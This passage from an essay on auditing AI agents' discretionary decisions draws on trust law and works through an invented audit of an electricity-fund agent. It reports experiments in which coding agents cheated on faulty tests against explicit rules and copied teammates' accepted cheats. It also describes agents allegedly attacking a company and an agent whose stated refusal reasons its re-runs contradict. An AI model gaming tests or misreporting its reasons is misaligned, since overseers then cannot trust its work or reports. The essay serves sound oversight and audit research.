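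The law puts no such pressure on software, which *Operational Agency* (2026) describes as property with no duties or liability of its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this should change as people supervise agents less closely. Under its proposal, the law could give agents duties, withdraw their permissions and confiscate their funds. A competent agent would then avoid harmful conduct if the penalty would set back its goal. The proposal works only if courts can tell agents apart, because penalizing the wrong agent would not deter the one that caused the harm. It also seems to suit only agents with continuing goals, since a later fine can't set back an agent whose task ended when it booked a flight.

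*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that companies could avoid liability by making an AI with no assets the defendant, so that injured people win in court but collect nothing. Compulsory insurance might help, but the law would need substantial restructuring first.

For now, people and companies are arguing over who pays for the harm AI agents cause. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major American banks have told customers they could be responsible for their agents' errors. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), California is suing OpenAI over 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liability will restrain an agent's conduct only if it falls on someone who can change the agent. A bank customer who pays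 for a mistaken transfer can stop using the agent but can't retrain it.

### One mistake, 50,000 times

The Supreme Court's tolerance of an honest mistake makes sense for an administrator who interprets a clause, loses in court and tries again. But an agent might make five million decisions before anyone complains, and a fault that affects 1% of them would harm 50,000 people. Each decision may also be too small to attract attention. Buyl and colleagues warn that seemingly minor choices by the people and programs that label training data can accumulate unnoticed.

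The fault may affect more than one company's agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a change that makes one model less safe could affect many products. They add that evaluation may also be simpler because evaluators have only a few models to understand.

Scale helps the auditor in another way. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that at least one example appears in a random sample of *n* is

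$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects 1% of an agent's decisions, a random sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the agent has made ten thousand decisions or five million. The auditor still has to recognise the fault. But reading 300 files is little work if it protects 50,000 people, and no comparable exercise exists for a family trust that makes a dozen payments a year.

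The Supreme Court did set a limit, saying that several wrong interpretations of the same provision, even honest ones, might show that an administrator is too incompetent to keep its discretion. For an agent, it makes more sense to count the causes of errors than the people affected. Fifty thousand underpayments from one misread instruction are one mistake, though an urgent one. If the developer corrects the mistake and the agent soon misreads the same instruction in another way, the operator should consider taking the decision away from the agent.

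### Would several agents be safer than one?

English law normally requires the trustees of a private trust to act unanimously, unless the deed says otherwise. One stubborn trustee can therefore block a bad payment. Courts are reluctant to relieve trustees of this requirement. In a 2019 case that Swinhoe-Standen describes, deadlocked trustees asked a judge to decide. The judge told them to try again first, and the court chose only after they failed.

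An operator could copy the arrangement by requiring three agents to approve each payment. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only 0.1% of bad payments. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%, the same as with one agent.

Agents that can read each other's work may be particularly bad at staying independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke those rules to pass the faulty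 test.

In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic label usually read "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. The following results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team or shared file | 7% |
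| An empty file, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. Vaid suggests two explanations: acceptance works as permission, and the file shows agents a method that passes. The labels clearly matter, but permission can't explain why so many agents copied rejected work.

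Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

In teams, a warning worked much better before the cheat had become accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the same cheat carried the accepted label.

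The experiments are limited evidence about joint decisions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. No agent needed another's consent, so the experiments did not test a unanimity rule. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, as a good co-trustee would. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

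Human trustees can also be poor checks on one another, as in *Turner*, where the family friends signed whatever they were sent. An operator can at least control what each agent sees. The three agents should decide separately, preferably using different models, and none should see another's answer until all have finished. If one objects, a person should read its objection before the payment goes out. Replacing an agent after a fault may also help. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation. When a fresh agent worked from their notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

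### Closer review or narrower powers?

Most of the usual reasons for deference are weaker for AI agents. Some people conclude that auditors should review agents more strictly than courts review trustees. Others conclude that agents should have less discretion, with narrow powers and fixed rules.

Closer review can mean reading more files and demanding better records, or accepting a smaller range of decisions. The arguments from scale and easy repetition support reading more files. They don't show that a grant of £600 is wrong just because the auditor would have given £500. *Trusts* (2021), an article for private-client lawyers, argues that without deference every question might have a right and a wrong answer, and even honest fiduciaries would constantly risk intervention. An agent won't resign in frustration, but its user would lose most of the benefit of delegating. The reviewer may also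 be the one who is wrong, as the judge in the Xerox case arguably was.

An auditor who became stricter after a bad result would also create the uncertainty that Illsley fears for businesses. Before the agent starts work, the auditor should decide how many files to read and what will trigger a fuller investigation. Vaid's reviewer also shows that finding faults is not enough if other agents can still read and copy the faulty work.

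Narrower powers avoid some of these problems, because a simple program can enforce a spending limit before any harm occurs. Staufer and colleagues found that agents built for businesses tended to have a narrower range of actions. One product, HubSpot's Breeze, works mainly inside a company's own databases, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

A written rule is much weaker than a limit the system enforces. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a clear rule against cheating, and in some conditions nearly all of them broke it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This would remove the reward for cheating, however the agents interpreted their instructions.

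Rules can produce bad decisions even when an agent follows them perfectly, for the reasons Hart gave. Suppose the university replaced its agent's discretion with a rule that a student qualifies only if last year's income form shows less than £15,000. Maya's form shows more, so the rule would refuse her every time, with or without the letter about her job. An auditor would find the decision authorised and consistent. The university could add an exception for lost jobs, but next year's difficult case may involve a flood or a parent's illness. A standard such as "serious financial hardship" covers all three. Lange similarly argues that developers have such broad discretion that their duties to users have to be open-ended standards.

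The better choice depends on the act. Nobody can recall a medical letter sent to the wrong inbox, so the university should prevent its agent from emailing one outside the institution. It should also cap what the agent can pay without approval. Within those limits, the agent can keep broad discretion over who is in hardship and how much they need. Auditors should check its decisions far more often than a court checks a trustee's, but still accept any that a reasonable grant officer could have made.

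## What would an audit of one AI agent's decisions look like?

The following example is invented, including every number not attributed to a named source. An electricity company has £200,000 to help customers who cannot pay their bills. It receives 2,000 applications, gives them to an AI agent and tells it to "help those in greatest need, fairly". The agent takes the applications one at a time, credits 1,000 households with an average of £200 each, and refuses the other 1,000. The company then asks an outside auditor whether the agent did its job. If a refusal counts as an award of £0, the auditor has 2,000 awards to examine.

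### Writing down the power and its purpose

The auditor first collects everything that set out what the agent could do. The agent could credit only household customers, with one award of up to £500 per household. It had to ask once for any missing document before refusing an applicant. On its website, the company told applicants that the money was for the households "least able to afford electricity". The agent's standing instructions also contained a line from the debt-collection team: "Prefer awards that bring an account up to date." The auditor records this line but doesn't consider it important.

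"Greatest need" can mean the household that is worse off or the one that would gain more from an award. A household that owes £1,500 may be worse off than one that owes £150, but a £150 award would clear all of the second household's debt and only a tenth of the first's. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models the same choice for caseworkers who allocate scarce help such as housing, and who may use their discretion to depart from a strict needs-based rule and give the help to the household that would gain more. The website's wording points to the worse-off household, so the auditor records the purpose as helping the worse off.

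The auditor also settles the sample sizes now, and what counts as a changed decision: a refusal that becomes a payment, a payment that becomes a refusal, or an amount that moves by more than £50. The auditor does all this before looking at any decisions, because someone who has already seen a refusal they dislike may well write the purpose so that the refusal counts as wrong.

### Did any award break a fixed rule?

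This check comes first because an award that the agent had no authority to make needs no further test. A simple program compares all 2,000 awards with the customer list and the £500 limit, and finds three breaches. The agent credited £450 to a landlord's business account, and gave two households £520 and £550. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) also separates whether an action is permitted from whether anyone agrees with it. In its tests, frontier models failed mainly in computation rather than judgement, and fixed checks removed the computation failures.

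The auditor has to read files to check the other two rules, because two applicants with different surnames may share a home, and a request for a missing document can take many forms. The auditor reads a random sample of 300 awards and finds no breaches. If 1% of awards broke a rule, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, or roughly 20 of the 2,000 awards. When a sample contains no breaches, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit, so the auditor would have to read about 600 files without finding a breach to lower the limit to 0.5%. A single breach among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

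A random sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose 40 people used a large-print form. If the agent had wrongly refused ten of them without asking for a missing document, and each case had an 85% chance of being outside the sample, the auditor would miss all ten about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Even finding one would not show that the form was the problem. The auditor therefore also reads all 40 files, which takes an afternoon, and in this example finds nothing wrong.

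### Would experienced people have decided very differently?

The auditor picks 60 files at random and gives them to a panel of three debt advisers and two members of the company's hardship team. The auditor tells them the fund's purpose, its limits and the average of £100 per application. Each panel member decides all 60 files alone, without seeing the agent's awards. For each file, the panel's range runs from its lowest figure to its highest.

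The agent's award is outside the range in 14 of the 60 files. That sounds bad until one asks how often a sixth panel member would be outside it. If six people are equally good at this and no two choose the same figure, each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. A sixth person would therefore be outside the other five's range in two files out of six, and in general a newcomer to a panel of *k* people would be outside it with probability

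$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

For 60 files, that is 20. Ties would lower the number, since several people may refuse the same applicant, but 14 is still not much evidence of bad judgement. An auditor who "corrected" all 14 awards would replace the agent's judgement with the panel's.

The direction of the differences is more informative, because 12 of the 14 awards were too low and two were too high. That is a gap of 10, and chance would usually produce a gap of no more than about 2√14, or 7.5. Eight of the 12 low awards went to households that owed the company more than £1,000, although only 13 of the 60 files involved debts that large. The auditor then checks all the applications and finds the same pattern.

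| Debt to the company | Applicants | Refused | Share refused | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than £1,000 | 400 | 280 | 70% | £60 |
| £1,000 or less | 1,600 | 720 | 45% | £110 |

A company might prefer a scoring formula or a second AI model to paying five people. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested both on real records of homeless households in St. Louis. Two small language models each ranked the households by vulnerability twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order, and neither model agreed much with the official scoring systems. For families and young people, those systems were also a poor guide to human judgement, predicting who received intensive help little better than chance, although a shortage of suitable housing may partly explain that.

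The models were small and are now old, so current models would probably be more consistent. The study also describes an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose between homeless households. Some favoured the household at greater risk, and others favoured the one more likely to stay housed. Without a stated purpose, the electricity company's panel could split in the same way, and the range of its answers would then be too wide to be much use.

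### What did a missing answer change?

The auditor compares the original forms with what the agent received and finds that scanning software lost the number of people in the home from 600 paper applications. That number matters because an income of £18,000 goes much further for one person than for five.

The auditor picks 400 of the 600 at random, restores the answer in half of them and re-runs all 400.

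| Version | Re-runs | Decisions that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answer restored | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| File unchanged | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The difference is 7 percentage points. Its margin of error, by the formula used for Maya's grant, is about 5 points, so the missing answer probably affected between 2% and 12% of these decisions. The best estimate for all 600 is 42 households, but the true number could be anywhere from 13 to 71.

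Six decisions changed in the unchanged files, which suggests that about six of the 20 changes would have happened anyway. Reporting that the lost answer changed 10% of decisions would therefore overstate its effect. A careful auditor would also run a control like the library notice in Maya's case, restoring an irrelevant answer, such as the best time to telephone, in 200 files. If 14 of those decisions changed, the estimated effect of household size would be only 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, and the auditor could not distinguish the effect from zero.

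When the agent reached each application, it could see how much of the fund remained, so every re-run has to show it the same balance it saw then. In Liu's negotiation benchmark, an automatic test confirms that the agent's starting instructions are identical, character for character, in all seven versions of a situation. The auditor can run the same kind of test here, allowing only the restored answer to differ.

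### Did the agent favour profitable customers?

Each file included the company's yearly profit from that customer, which the agent did not need. The 500 most profitable customers received an average of £110, and the other 1,500 received about £97. Awards had a standard deviation of £115, so chance would usually produce a gap of no more than

$$2\times 115\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{1500}}\approx £12$$

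The actual gap is about £13, only just larger. To find out whether the profit figure caused it, the auditor re-runs 200 files from profitable customers, replacing the figure with a low one. The average award falls by £1. The individual changes have a standard deviation of £30, so the margin of error is about £4, and the profit figure probably accounts for no more than £5 of the gap.

The rest has to do with debt. The company counts unpaid bills against profit, and none of the 500 most profitable customers owed more than £1,000. The other 1,100 customers with debts of £1,000 or less also received £110 on average. An auditor who stopped at the first comparison would have wrongly accused the agent of considering how profitable customers were.

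The auditor goes back to the line from the debt-collection team, because £200 can bring a small account up to date but not a large one. The auditor re-runs the files of the 400 applicants with large debts, half with the line and half without it.

| Instructions | Re-runs | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the debt-collection line | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Without it | 200 | 96 | 48% |

The line raises the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, plus or minus about 10. Because of it, 88 of the 400 households probably did not get a payment, though the number could be from about 50 to 126. The line also benefits the company, since a customer who is up to date is more likely to keep paying. It turned the agent away from the purpose the company had advertised, even if the debt-collection team meant no harm.

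Deleting the profit figure would not have helped these households, because the size of their debt carries much of the same information. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found a similar limit. Correcting the decisions that sex, race or another protected characteristic had changed brought different groups' success rates closer together, but not close enough to meet the usual American legal standard. Seemingly legitimate facts about the applicants were still correlated with those characteristics.

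The result for the profit figure is reassuring only if the test could have detected a real effect. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and hide it. The method detected 85% of these planted biases. The auditor could give a copy of the electricity company's agent a similar instruction about profitable customers and see whether the £1 becomes much larger.

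Testing many facts creates the opposite risk. If the auditor tries 20 irrelevant facts and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the 5% by the number of facts they tested.

### Do the agent's reasons match the re-runs?

The agent wrote a reason for every refusal. The auditor picks 40 refusals of households with large debts where the agent mentioned a high income but not debt. The auditor then re-runs each case twice, once with the income lowered by £5,000 and once with the debt cut to £300.

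*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) compares an AI companion's claims about itself with its logs and code, and classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. An audit of one agent's decisions can use the same labels.

| Result | Refusals | Label for the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the change in income alters the decision | 11 | Supported |
| Only the change in debt alters it | 19 | Contradicted |
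| Both alter it, or neither does | 10 | Unresolved |

About 3% of re-runs change by chance, so two or three of these 80 results may be wrong. With only 40 refusals, the share of contradicted reasons could be from about 32% to 63%. The auditor should not count the ten unresolved cases as supported, because if neither change alters a decision, it may depend on something the auditor has not tested.

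The company copied these reasons into its refusal letters. A household told that its income is too high will probably send in its payslips, and has no reason to question how the agent treated its debt. The company therefore needs to write to these households again, even if some of them still receive nothing.

### Which awards should change?

| Finding | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| £450 credited to a landlord's business account | Reverse the credit |
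| Two households paid £20 and £50 over the limit | Approve the extra, and make the payment system enforce the limit |
| 600 paper applications with no household size | Send them all back with the answer restored |
| 280 refusals of households with large debts | Send them back with the debt-collection line removed |

Some households are in both of the last two groups, so the company should make both corrections before anyone decides again. The statistics suggest that the debt-collection line cost 88 households a payment, but they do not show which ones. Barach's method can help find them. It replaces the facts that should not count, scores each application again, and ranks the affected decisions by how far the score moves. On American census data, reviewing 5% of decisions in this way found 55% of the people whom the original scoring had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group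 membership. The comparison favors the method, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes in this same test, but the method is still a sensible way to use limited staff time.

The electricity company can rerun each of the 280 refused cases five times without the line and accept the majority result. A member of the hardship team should read the cases that split three to two.

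New payments will probably cost about £27,000. In the earlier test, 15 of the 20 changed awards went up, which suggests that about 45 of the 600 paper applicants would receive more. Adding the 88 households with large debts makes 133 payments of roughly £200 each. Because of sampling error alone, the true cost could be anywhere from about £18,000 to £35,000. The fund is empty, but the company caused both problems and should pay from its own money. About 15 paper applicants would receive less on a second decision, and the company should leave their awards unchanged because it has already credited their bills.

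The instruction should also be rewritten, and a better version would be: "Give priority to the households least able to afford electricity, considering income, household size and health. Ignore what they owe us and whether an award would clear it." Adding a rule that everyone with a large debt must be paid would be a mistake, because 48% of those households were refused even when the instruction had no debt-collection line.

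"Fairly" is still vague. In Lukk's tests, models gave people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, $795 more on average if they said they were doing something about it. Some charities would approve of this, and others would call it a reward for saying the right thing. The company should decide whether the cause of hardship counts and put the answer in the instruction. *Fair Like Us?* also warns that a model's fairness can depend on the prompt's wording, so the company should try the new wording on a few hundred old applications before next year's round.

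### What does current guidance leave out?

The closest official guidance is a framework for AI agents that Singapore's government launched in January 2026, described in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, updated it in June. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), tells organisations to log what their agents do, audit them regularly, and repeat tests many times, sometimes with small changes to the input. It warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. It also suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule an agent, because a very low rate may mean they are approving everything.

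All of this would have helped the electricity company. In one of the framework's case studies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need. The testers read its reasoning and found that it sometimes treated those details as relevant, or assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. They could then write more specific instructions.

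But the framework's sections on testing and monitoring do not specify how many decisions to check, or how sure an auditor can be after finding no problems. They recommend testing whether an agent completes its task accurately and follows policy, which works well for the £500 limit but helps much less with a £60 award that only two of the five panel members would have made. IMDA does recommend using monitoring results in further training and testing, but that would not help the 88 households the agent has already refused.

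Other guidance focuses on records. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, written for financial firms, recommends logging an agent's input data, its reasons for choosing each tool and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The electricity company could have followed this advice fully and still had a log full of refusals attributed to income. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a proposal to an internet standards body, aims to let auditors reconstruct the chain from a user's intention to the agent's action. That would make the debt-collection line easier to find, but an auditor would still need the re-runs to measure its effect.

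These records have no settled format yet. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail*, another proposal, says that suppliers use incompatible logs that someone could alter without detection. European and international standards bodies are working on two standards for AI logging, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither was final. According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft covers which events to log and how to monitor a system after release. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include a logging requirement, to December 2027 and August 2028.

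Buyl and colleagues argued in 2025 that overseeing discretion in AI training needs a statistical approach, with measurements that people can check over time. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes reviewing as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of uncaught errors below a chosen limit. Each decision's confidence score is used to choose which ones a person should review. With a limit of 1%, about 20 errors could go uncaught among 2,000 awards. The method requires a reviewer who can tell whether a decision was an error, so the electricity company would first have to decide how far outside the panel's range an award must be to count as an error.

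*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) adds that even logs that seem comprehensive may not support an accurate audit, and proposes also testing the agent in selected situations. Perhaps none of this year's 2,000 applications came from someone who had just left hospital or fled a violent partner. The auditor could write a few dozen such applications with the debt advisers' help, mix them with ordinary ones, and see how the agent handles them before a real person in that position applies.
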